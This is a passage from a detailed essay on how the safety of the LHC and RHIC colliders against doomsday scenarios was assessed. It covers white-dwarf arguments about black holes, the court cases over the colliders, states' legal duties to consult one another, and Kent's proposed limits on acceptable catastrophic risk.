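| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | About 2,000 years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the hole's mass | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years or more | 10 million years (neutron star) |

Five dimensions are possible only if space is warped in a special way, and a black hole would then take at least about 300,000 years to consume the Earth. With seven or more dimensions, it would take longer than the five billion years or so that the Sun will probably last, so there would be no danger even if nothing else were known. For five and six, Giddings and Mangano wrote that the times were "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

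### What old stars rule out

They therefore looked for something that would stop a fast neutral hole, and chose white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars. A typical white dwarf has the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. With six dimensions, the heaviest hole the LHC could make, at 14 TeV, would stop after passing through about half the matter along the diameter of a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun. With seven dimensions, stopping the hole would take a star about 10% heavier.

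The star must also receive enough cosmic rays. Strong magnetic fields drain energy from incoming particles, so only white dwarfs with fairly weak fields are useful. Giddings and Mangano assumed the least favourable case, in which all cosmic rays are iron nuclei. Even then, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

Any one of these holes could destroy the star. A white dwarf is so much denser than the Earth that a hole would consume it about 19,000 times faster. Yet Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, as estimated from how far they have cooled. One of them, WD1236-495, is 1.1 times as heavy as the Sun and at least a billion years old. Another measurement suggested that the oldest star on the list was lighter than Giddings and Mangano had assumed, but their argument doesn't depend on any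 single star.

A black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies only if the extra dimensions affect gravity at distances beyond about 20 nanometres. The survival of old white dwarfs rules out black holes that never evaporate if that distance exceeds about 1.5 nanometres. So in every case that would threaten the Earth, the old white dwarfs should already have vanished. Giddings and Mangano also used the fastest plausible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars, so errors in their assumptions should mostly make the true margin wider.

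The argument does not rely on a theory of what happens inside a black hole, because its growth depends on its pull at a distance, where the physics is well tested. The argument is therefore much stronger than the Moon calculation for RHIC, which depended on guesses about how many strangelets would survive the impact.

Neutron stars, which are denser still, would stop practically anything, but their strong magnetic fields keep most cosmic rays of the right energy from reaching the surface. Giddings and Mangano suggested that cosmic rays could instead strike a companion star and make neutral black holes there, which would fly on into the neutron star unaffected by its field. This works if a reasonable share of cosmic rays are protons. High-energy neutrinos would also work, but nobody had yet detected neutrinos at such energies, and Giddings and Mangano did not treat the limit based on them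 as absolutely certain.

Ellis and colleagues adopted these results and dealt with the other fears more quickly. They used RHIC's data to argue that strangelets were even less likely at the LHC. They also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might make protons decay. The 2003 group had calculated that a monopole would destroy only a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. CERN's web page *The safety of the LHC* addressed a worry Teller would have recognised, that the beam might start runaway fusion in the carbon block that absorbs it. Fusion requires the fuel to be compressed, and a beam arriving from one side would not compress it. Someone had also worried about a nitrogen tank in the tunnel, but the tunnel did not contain one.

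### What the Council received and decided

The president of the CERN Council asked for an independent opinion from the Scientific Policy Committee, twenty outside scientists who advise the Council. Five of them formed a panel: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. 't Hooft had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and had worked on black holes. The panel reviewed and endorsed both the safety group's report and the Giddings and Mangano paper, and the full committee agreed unanimously.

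This was a better arrangement than Brookhaven's, where the laboratory director chose the reviewers and announced the conclusion before they had written anything. At CERN the governing body requested the review, and the second set of reviewers judged work they had not written. But they were physicists who advised CERN on its science, and nobody had the job Calogero had proposed for RHIC, of arguing the opposite case.

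In September 2008, CERN announced that the safety report had gone to the Council in June and described the committee's unanimous endorsement. The announcement did not mention a vote on the risk. Robert Aymar, CERN's director-general, said that with this report the laboratory had "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary", according to Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008). The Council seems to have taken note of the finding and let the start-up go ahead. There is no sign that the governments set a limit on acceptable risk or formally accepted any.

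### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, a few weeks before the first beams, Plaga published a different scenario. He called Giddings and Mangano's paper excellent and did not dispute its calculations, but he objected that they had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and ones that never evaporate. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had proposed a model in which small black holes evaporate very slowly, then radiate more as they gain mass.

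Plaga calculated that such a hole, trapped in the Earth, could grow within milliseconds until its radiation pushed matter away as fast as gravity drew it in. It would then stay about the same size and keep radiating. In his example, the hole weighs about a kilogram and gives off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is 1,300 times the heat flow from the Earth's interior, or the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second. Near the surface, it would devastate the area around CERN, and deeper down it would heat the whole planet.

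The same black hole inside a white dwarf would be hard to notice because its radiation would be about 10,000 times weaker than the star's own, and it would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. If Plaga was right, the survival of old white dwarfs was no evidence against this kind of black hole.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied to Plaga the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. By Hawking's formula, a hole of the size Plaga described should emit about a tenth of a microwatt. His figure was 10²³ times higher, even though he had assumed that radiation was weaker than Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano traced the contradiction to his use of the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and its size, which does not apply while the extra dimensions still matter.

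Plaga answered that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms and had used the ordinary one only to set its scale. This doesn't rescue the scenario, because setting the scale that way is what makes the power so large. He also mentioned setting the scale at the much greater mass where ordinary gravity certainly applies. The radiation then becomes negligible, and the hole behaves like the stable kind that the white dwarfs rule out. Casadio and Harms themselves argued against catastrophic growth in a 2009 paper with a third physicist. Plaga replied that they had left out values of one parameter that experiments still allowed.

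His stronger objection concerned black holes lighter than three times the Planck mass, which might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Giddings and Mangano had left these out because nobody can reliably calculate how they behave, and their reply did not address the objection. This leaves a gap in the white-dwarf argument, though it matters only if the holes do not evaporate but do lose their charge.

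Plaga concluded that there was a "definite residual risk", without estimating its size, and proposed three cheap precautions. CERN would raise the energy by a factor of about two at a time, analyse more than the planned one in ten million collisions, and stop the machine at once if anything looked like a long-lived black hole. CERN had originally planned to begin at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider, but technical problems unrelated to black holes cut this to 3.5 times.

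### "No danger" instead of a probability

The wording became firmer between the technical calculations and the public statements. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the Policy Committee's panel of "no danger of whatever kind". Aymar told the press in September that any suggestion of a risk was "pure fiction". Nobody gave a probability of disaster or said how small one would have to be to be acceptable.

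There is a good case for leaving out a probability. No record of past events could show how likely quantum mechanics is to be wrong about black holes, so any figure would have been a guess that looked like a measurement. Compton's three in a million circulated for decades with no known calculation behind it. The reviewers could instead point to several unlikely conditions that would all have to hold for the Earth to be in danger. Calogero had worried that a single surprise could undermine several of the arguments about strangelets at once. For black holes, the link between two of the conditions supports the safety argument, because a discovery that overturned Hawking radiation would probably overturn the Schwinger mechanism too. The holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Sun rules out charged holes.

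The objection to saying "no danger" is that it leaves no room for error in an argument that had already changed twice. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists replaced one rationale for black-hole safety with another as theory changed. In 1999 they argued that gravity was too weak to make black holes, in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 that white dwarfs showed black holes would be harmless even if they didn't evaporate. The conclusion stayed the same each time. According to the paper, this does not make the LHC dangerous, and the newer arguments did not refute the older ones. Most physicists still expect the holes to evaporate. But someone who had heard the first two explanations could reasonably have asked how confident CERN was in the third.

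CERN could have answered without inventing a probability, by stating which steps were almost certain and which were less so. Giddings and Mangano had done this for neutrinos, but CERN's public material often did not. Its website quoted Hawking and the astrophysicist Edward Kolb arguing that cosmic rays hit the Earth or the Moon with more energy than the collider produces and nothing happens, although the safety group had shown that this argument fails for neutral black holes. The quotations were good evidence that experts were not worried, even though some of them gave the public a flawed argument.

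A governing body that hears there is no danger also has no risk to weigh against the benefits. If the Council had heard that the risk was tiny but uncertain, its members would have had to ask whether the physics was worth the risk.

### Who had a say

CERN listed twenty member states in 2008. Eleven were in western and southern Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece), four were Nordic (Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark), and five had been communist until 1989 (Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic). Six other countries, including the United States and Russia, were observers, as were the European Commission and UNESCO. Observers could follow the discussion but had no vote. China was neither a member nor an observer, and neither was any country in Africa or Latin America.

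Oversight by twenty governments is a real improvement on oversight by one. Any of them could have demanded more evidence, and the president of the CERN Council, which represents them, requested the independent opinion. No comparable body of governments oversaw Brookhaven. A government embarrassed to stop a project it had paid for might also find it easier to object when others shared the cost.

CERN's member states had about 470 million people, roughly 7% of the world's population. The United States, which decided on RHIC by itself, had about 4.5%. Two-thirds of humanity lived in countries that were neither members nor observers of CERN. The member governments had all chosen to pay for the collider and expected to share in its discoveries, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a government with no stake in the project would have accepted.

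According to CERN, experts from Japan, Russia and the United States examined and endorsed the safety papers. They vouched for the physics as individuals and had no authority to accept a risk for their countries.

### The LHC's record and the next collider

The LHC produced no sign of black holes or of any other danger. CERN reported in 2011 that the first heavy-ion data had confirmed the main assumptions behind the safety argument about strangelets. Collisions also narrowed the range of theories in which the LHC could make black holes. In 2008 experiments allowed a Planck scale as low as about 1 TeV, but by 2016 LHC searches had raised the lower limit to 3.5 TeV. Physicists do not expect an object to behave as a black hole unless its mass is several times the Planck scale. If the threshold is five times the Planck scale, it is now above 17 TeV, more than the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV.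 Giddings and Mangano's more cautious factor of three puts it at 10.5 TeV, within the design energy, so the LHC's own results do not quite rule out black holes.

The Policy Committee's panel warned that the white-dwarf argument "would need further work" before it could apply to colliders of much higher energy. The panel had no such reservation about vacuum decay, because cosmic rays collide head-on in space at energies that no accelerator on Earth will ever reach.

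In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) studied the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, which could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. They found that the existence of white dwarfs rules out stable charged black holes at this energy. In theories with six dimensions, it also rules out stable neutral ones if the Planck scale is below 7.3 TeV. Above that, the heavier black holes might pass through the star. The collider could make black holes if the Planck scale were as high as about 14 TeV, so white dwarfs do not rule out stable neutral ones for Planck scales between 7.3 and about 14 TeV.

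Despite this gap, the black holes could threaten the Earth only if they did not evaporate, and most would fly off into space. By Sokolov and Pshirkov's formulas, any that stayed would take more than two million years to consume the Earth. The two physicists expect better measurements of cosmic rays, or of neutrinos and neutron stars, to settle the matter.

CERN could finish the safety study for its proposed collider before governments commit the money, whereas the physicists who reviewed RHIC and the LHC were judging machines that were already nearly complete. The new collider would begin by colliding electrons with positrons at energies far below the LHC's, and would collide protons only in a later stage. CERN also lacks the money to build it. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, considers the scientific case clear but construction far from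 guaranteed, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that CERN faced difficult negotiations over a cost of about 16 billion euros.

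## Lawsuits against the colliders and the duty to consult other states

Most of the world's governments had no vote on either collider. From 1999, a few private citizens brought cases in the United States, Switzerland and Germany and applied to the European Court of Human Rights. They lost every time, usually before a judge had considered whether the collider was safe.

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the argument about RHIC, sued in 1999 and again in 2000 to stop Brookhaven from running the collider. A court dismissed his claim in 2001, after collisions had begun. Press accounts report the dismissal but not the judge's reasons.

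### Sancho and Wagner in Hawaii

In March 2008 Wagner tried again, this time against the LHC. He and Luis Sancho, a Spanish citizen living in Hawaii, filed a complaint there without a lawyer, warning of strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles. They named the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, Fermilab (the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago) and CERN. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of the two men told the *New York Times* that he had added CERN to save expenses and did not know whether it would turn up. CERN did not appear, and the Swiss embassy wrote that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how it had received the complaint.

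The case therefore depended on the role of the American agencies. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to study the environmental impact of any "major Federal action" before taking it, and the plaintiffs argued that nobody had done this for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled on the question in September, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). She considered the government's share of the funding and its control over the project. It had paid $531 million of a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and earlier courts had found that 10% was too little. It had no vote on CERN's Council, and it had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets. She concluded that the LHC was not a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction.

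Gillmor acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but wrote that Congress had not passed the Act to bring such debates into federal court. She held that policy disagreements belonged in the political process. This is a fair reading of the Act, but the political process could not have given the plaintiffs what they wanted. Congress could have cut off American funding, but by Gillmor's own findings it could not have stopped the collider.

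Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against him in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). They held that he lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury, a link between the injury and what the defendant did, and a likelihood that winning would help. Wagner failed on all three. They found that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and that the American government's failure to write an impact statement would not be the cause if the Earth were destroyed. A ruling for Wagner would also have changed nothing, because nobody had properly served CERN with the complaint and so it was not a party. The judges marked their decision as not precedent. By then the LHC had been colliding protons at half its design energy for about five months.

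An injury must also be particular to the plaintiff. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), in a brief for a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates, argued that Wagner's was not. The rule stops people from suing over general complaints about government, but it fits badly here because a disaster that kills everyone could never be particular to one plaintiff.

American judges have also disagreed about whether a small probability of harm counts as an injury. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, because two to four of its nearly half a million members were expected to get skin cancer as a result. The Supreme Court was stricter in 2009, and *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (Mank 2011) considers how much of the earlier decision survived. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would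 have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 2010, far more than four cancers. But the pesticide was almost certain to hurt somebody, while the collider was almost certainly harmless. Wagner also had no agreed probability of disaster to cite.

### CERN's immunity and the application to Strasbourg

Suing CERN in Switzerland was even harder. A German woman living in Zurich tried in June 2008, and the Swiss courts dismissed her case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. Most international organisations have this protection so that a judge in one member state can't take control of a body that belongs to all of them.

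In return, CERN must offer some other way to settle disputes. Its agreement with France provides for arbitration in some cases, while its agreement with Switzerland specifies only "appropriate methods". In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson found no sign that any opponent of the LHC had tried this. He thought trying might well be pointless, since CERN would control the form of the proceedings.

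CERN has no such immunity in the United States. Johnson argued that Illinois would have been a better place to sue than Hawaii, because Fermilab was due to handle about an eighth of the collider's data, which gave CERN a real connection with the state. Nobody tested the idea, and an Illinois judge who ruled against CERN would still have had no obvious way to make a laboratory in Geneva obey.

Opponents also brought a case against Austria, a CERN member, at the European Court of Human Rights. They asked for interim measures, an urgent order to keep the machine off while the court considered their complaint. On 29 August 2008, less than two weeks before the first beam, the court refused in a short email that gave no reasons. The refusal did not settle whether a government violates its citizens' right to life by taking part in such a project.

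### The German Constitutional Court

The woman who had sued in Zurich also sued Germany, which has no immunity in its own courts. She wanted the government to use its seat at CERN to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. That summer, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), written by a physicist on the German parliament's research staff, had examined the possible dangers. The administrative court in Cologne rejected her claim two days before the first beam, and a higher court agreed. She then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that Germany was failing in its duty to protect her life.

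The court refused to take the case in February 2010, but its decision (BVerfG 2010) set out the clearest standard that any judge applied to a collider. The worse the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the state must act. An apocalyptic result from a scientific project must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. Where scientists discuss a comprehensible way for it to happen, or at least cannot entirely rule one out, the state must take precautions and end any part it has in the project.

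The German plaintiff lost because she had not shown that there was a danger to protect her from. The judges required anyone giving such a warning to explain coherently how the disaster would happen and to address the arguments against it. She relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about." They held her to this requirement despite the scale of the alleged harm, because otherwise anyone could block an experiment by announcing a catastrophe designed to fit it.

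They also kept the courts' role small. The government must gather the evidence and assess the risk, and a court checks that it has done so but does not substitute its own opinion. A theory does not raise a reasonable doubt just because the majority of scientists cannot disprove it. All citizens have to bear any uncertainty beyond that, because research would otherwise be impossible.

The standard and the test for invoking it are both strict, so much depends on which doubts count as scientific. The judges were in a weak position to decide this. Their summary of the majority view included the simple cosmic-ray argument, which CERN's own reviewers had shown to fail for neutral black holes. The summary also mentioned white dwarfs, so the mistake did not affect the result, but nobody in the case seems to have corrected it.

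The judges did not decide whether Germany's duty to protect life applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. If it doesn't, governments could escape the duty by running a dangerous project together.

A later German ruling was blunter. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes it as calling a hazard from the LHC "impossible" given the scientific knowledge of the time and CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports.

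### Judging the scientists when you can't judge the science

Johnson wrote his article because he expected judges to face more doomsday claims, such as ones about genetic engineering or artificially intelligent machines, and thought they had no good way to handle them. He first argued that American courts can stop an activity solely because it is too dangerous. His best example is a 1946 Kentucky case in which a railway asked the court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine under a mountainside. The trial judge refused because a landslide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeal court reversed him, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

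Johnson then found that each of the usual legal tools failed. To get a temporary order, for example, a plaintiff can show that the case raises serious questions and that refusing the order would do far more harm than granting it. The second part is easy to show when the harm is the loss of the Earth, but a judge who cannot follow the physics has no way to tell whether the questions are serious.

American courts screen expert witnesses partly by asking whether other scientists accept their theories, but here the plaintiffs were challenging the judgment of those scientists. The courts also ask whether a theory can be tested, and in this case the only decisive test would have been the disaster itself. In a talk at CERN in August 2008, John Ellis said that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within a few weeks everyone would know his group's safety report was right.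 Johnson pointed out that a few weeks of operation could not show this even on the report's own physics, because a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time.

Cost-benefit analysis was no more reliable. Posner had estimated that RHIC would make a net loss of $100 million. His estimate included a one-in-a-million chance, over ten years, of a catastrophe that would cost $500 trillion. Johnson replaced Posner's guesses about the benefits and the value of a life with others that seemed equally reasonable, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion.

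He concluded that judges should look at the people and the process, as they do with any witness, and ask four questions.

- **How settled is the theory?** The safety argument about black holes had already changed twice, and Ellis himself called the subject fast-moving.
- **How likely is a mistake in the work?** The physicists who reviewed RHIC had misread what their own figures meant. Of the eight white dwarfs in CERN's safety case, five depended on a single paper from 2007, whose authors had no reason to think anyone's safety would rest on it. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos left out one reaction of lithium when they predicted the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954. It exploded with 15 megatons instead of five, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
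- **Could the group be fooling itself?** Particle physicists are a small community who all know one another, and thousands of them had spent years on the LHC. Ellis called its critics "nuts".
- **What do the reviewers stand to gain?** Johnson compared CERN to a drug company that declares its own product safe on the word of its own staff. Even Giddings, the outside author of the black hole paper, was due to take up a visiting post there.

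He thought a judge could order a halt on any one of these grounds, after using the court's power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. He would not say whether the LHC should stop, and he was not especially worried about it.

Some of Johnson's evidence is thin. He describes a talk in which Ellis asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought the black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser pointer. Johnson took this as a sign of pressure on dissenters, but it sounds like a joke. His list of errors is much stronger evidence, because it shows that good physicists had already made mistakes in this kind of paper.

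The case for deferring to the experts is that none of this is evidence about black holes. A biased physicist can be right, and the evidence from old stars is the same whoever presents it. The traits that worried Johnson, such as new theory, complicated arguments and reviewers with careers in the field, are common to nearly all research at the frontier. A judge who halted research because of any one of them would stop a lot of harmless work and have little reason to think the public was safer. The German judges added the constitutional point that voters can remove a government that misjudges a risk, but not a court that does so.

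Johnson replied that if judges always defer, a scientific community becomes the final judge of its own conduct. This is a serious objection to what happened with the LHC. The German court deferred to the government, the government relied on the prevailing scientific opinion, and people at CERN had made most of the detailed case for that opinion.

Johnson's questions work poorly for deciding whether to stop a collider, but well for deciding whether someone else should check its safety. A court that found the reviewers too close to the project could order a new review by outsiders and leave the physics to them. If the fear turned out to be groundless, this would also cost much less than stopping the machine.

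### What states owe one another

Governments had a legal route that Wagner did not, because international law limits the harm one country may do to another. The United States had won the leading case, over fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, that damaged land in Washington state. In 1941, four years before Trinity, the tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. But it required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and a hypothetical fire in the atmosphere would not have met that standard.

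The law now covers risks as well as injuries. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on preventing harm across borders. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state, and they define this to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles:

1. The state where the activity takes place must assess the risk before authorising it.
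2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, that state must notify the states likely to suffer and send them the technical information. It should then wait up to six months for their reply before deciding.
3. If they ask, it must consult them and look for a solution that everyone can accept.
4. If they cannot agree, it may go ahead, but must take their interests into account.

A state can withhold information vital to its national security. The articles are not a treaty, and they bind governments only where they match customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory.

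The International Court of Justice has confirmed much of this as customary law. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, it held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, but it left the content of the assessment to each state. In 2015 it ruled that Costa Rica had broken the law by failing to assess the risk from a road it had built along the river border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. In the same judgment, the court found that Nicaragua did not need a full assessment for its own dredging of the river, because the work posed no risk of significant harm across the border.

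In July 2025 the court gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which is not binding but carries great weight. It applied the duty of prevention to the climate system, which belongs to no single country. It said the seriousness of a risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm, and states should not delay prevention because the science is uncertain. It also held that states owe these duties to all other states, so a country can complain even if it has suffered no more than others. The American rule, by contrast, requires harm particular to the plaintiff.

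A danger to the whole planet fits these principles well in one respect, because every state counts as one likely to be affected. The host state would have to assess the risk before starting, and it could break the law by failing to do so, even if nothing went wrong. If it found a real but tiny chance of disaster, it would have to notify some 190 other governments and listen to them, though none would have a veto.

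The weak point of the duty to consult is the risk assessment, which the state that wants the project carries out itself. The Commission set no minimum probability for a risk to count. According to its commentary, a risk exists if a properly informed observer would recognise one, so a state has nothing to notify if physics rules the disaster out. All the reviews of RHIC and the LHC concluded that there was no danger. The climate opinion does not change this much, because it concerned greenhouse gases, which hardly any scientist doubts are harmful.

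The articles do contain a partial remedy. A state with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk can ask for a written explanation, then insist on consultations, and in some cases ask the host to suspend the activity for a reasonable time during the consultations. For the LHC, such a state could have asked France and Switzerland, since the tunnel runs under both. It would have had to act quickly, because CERN published its safety report less than three months before the first beam, while the articles allow six months for a reply to a formal notification.

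No state is known to have used these rules, or the older ones, against a collider or against the risk that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The Trinity test was secret. By 2008 information about the collider risk was public, but a government that wanted to object would have needed physicists who believed in the danger, and about half the world's particle physicists worked with CERN.

States have gone to court over bomb tests for other reasons. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. They complained about radioactive fallout, which their scientists could measure. The court dropped the case in 1974, after France announced it would stop atmospheric testing.

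## How small a risk of catastrophe is acceptable

The German Constitutional Court held that an apocalypse must be "practically excluded", but gave no number. The physicists who reviewed the bomb and the colliders gave none either. Compton is the only person reported to have named a tolerable risk, in a magazine interview fourteen years after the Trinity test. In 2003 Kent tried to work out an acceptable risk by converting each probability into expected deaths, which makes the figures easy to compare.

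| Source of the figure | Probability of catastrophe | Kind of figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton on the atomic bomb, as reported in 1959 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Estimate | About 7,000 |
| Dar's group on RHIC, if strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Bound | At most 120 |
| Dar's group on RHIC, if they destroy stars slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Bound | At most 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues on RHIC, weakest revised bound | 10⁻⁵ | Bound | At most 60,000 |
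| Jaffe and colleagues on RHIC, the bound they favoured | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Bound | At most 0.12 |

The RHIC figures cover the ten years the collider was due to run and a world population of six billion. Compton's uses the 1945 population of about 2.3 billion. Compton's figure is the only one presented as an estimate of how likely the disaster was, and it probably has no calculation behind it. All the others are compatible with a true risk of zero. The table therefore does not show that RHIC was more dangerous than Trinity.

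### Kent's limits

Nobody would call an experiment's effect on public health negligible if it was certain to kill one person. Kent applies the same standard to an uncertain disaster. If a disaster would kill all six billion people alive, a probability of one in six billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, amounts to one expected death, so a negligible risk has to be well below that. None of the bounds in the table meets this standard. The last one comes closest, but Kent points out that it meets the standard only if a one-in-eight chance of killing somebody counts as negligible.

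People accept a personal risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, without a thought. Kent argues that comparing this with the risk of a global catastrophe is misleading, because the catastrophe would kill everyone at once. He relies on two principles from risk analysis, that sensible people are averse to risk and that a thousand deaths are at least a thousand times as bad as one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120. He guesses that the public would have accepted fewer than ten or so certain deaths for the sake of RHIC, and he is sure that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120.

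Kent derives a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required site operators to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 10⁻⁵ a year, and to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The accidents these rules cover would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent uses five as an example. A 10⁻⁶ annual chance of killing five people is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing that by six billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵, so a government that applied the same policy to the whole planet would want the annual risk of catastrophe to be well below 10⁻¹⁵.

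Kent is right to count total deaths, but this step is open to challenge because the Board's figures apply to each exposed person. By that measure, a 10⁻⁶ annual chance of destroying the Earth is a 10⁻⁶ risk to each person, and the main bound from Dar's group, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, passes easily. But a hazard that separately exposed each of six billion people to a 10⁻⁶ annual risk would kill about 6,000 of them every year, and no regulator would license a physics experiment that did so. The exact figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less certain than it looks, since it depends on how few people happen to live near waste sites.

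Kent's strictest limit counts people who have not been born. Suppose that humanity could last for the billion years the Earth has left, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years. Then the number of future lives is

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷

which is about ten million times the present population. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude and accepts that it raises hard questions, such as who bears the cost when a person never exists. In its favour, the Board's own rules already gave people living at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now. He also suggests a way for readers to find out what they think: would it be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet fit for life? The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes is putting a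 high value on later generations.

The strangelet bounds meet neither of the two stricter limits. The main bound from Dar's group is about two million times too weak for the waste-site limit, and even the bound that Jaffe's panel favoured is about 2,000 times too weak. The panel's vacuum-decay bound for gold collisions, by contrast, is 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, which meets even the limit that counts future generations. Kent concluded that the strangelet bounds could not establish RHIC's safety by themselves. He did not conclude that RHIC was unsafe, and he left open whether the theoretical arguments could establish its safety.

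### Objections to counting deaths this way

Alvaro De Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent cited the remark as a warning to anyone inclined to trust a laboratory's chosen scientists on questions of risk. A similar objection is reasonable, because the multiplication gives the actual expected number of deaths only if the true risk is as high as the bound allows, and nobody in the argument thought it was. De Rujula's group, however, had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own, and anyone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to accept the highest risk it allows.

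Other critics told Kent that he had considered the possible harm but not the benefits of taking the risk. He thought this partly fair. Research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that may well be larger than 10⁻¹⁵, so a limit as strict as the one for nuclear waste could be too cautious. The objection doesn't affect his point about the 120 deaths, however, because people who would refuse to run RHIC if it meant 120 deaths already know what RHIC is for. Brookhaven had also only ever argued that the risk was negligible, and defending the risk by its benefits would mean giving up that claim.

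Benefits matter much more in Compton's case. If the bomb could prevent the invasion of Japan that Truman's advisers feared, that might have justified 7,000 expected deaths. But that figure leaves out everyone who would never be born, and the justification depends on whether the bomb was needed to end the war.

Some critics thought such strict limits would make progress impossible, but Kent would not accept this without examples. Regulators already worked with limits of 10⁻⁶, and he saw no reason why careful work could not reduce the risk from a specific mechanism to many orders of magnitude below that. At RHIC, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds. He accepted that his approach might delay or rule out some experiments, and said people should change it if it proved unworkable everywhere.

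People don't put survival above everything else. They climb mountains and ride motorcycles, and perhaps humanity as a whole should be allowed to take such risks too. Kent called this arguable, but replied that public policy counts lives because that is the value people share most widely, and that nobody had built a consensus on any other. He could have added that mountaineers choose the risks they take.

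### The asteroid test

Several people who helped to make policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more forgiving standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact might well wipe out humanity, though this is not certain, so the natural extinction risk is put at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in the cautious version, far smaller.

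Calogero proposed a more cautious version of the asteroid test, in which a human project should carry a risk well below the natural one, perhaps by a factor of ten thousand. He said he would probably approve a worthwhile project if someone could reliably guarantee that its risk was below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year. The main bound from Dar's group is twice the limit in the ordinary asteroid test. The bound Jaffe's panel favoured, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is within that limit but twice Calogero's.

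Kent found that many thoughtful people were drawn to this reasoning and that equally thoughtful people considered it irrational, as he did. Nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The risk from asteroids is also a poor measure of what humanity has to accept, because engineers were already considering how to deflect them.

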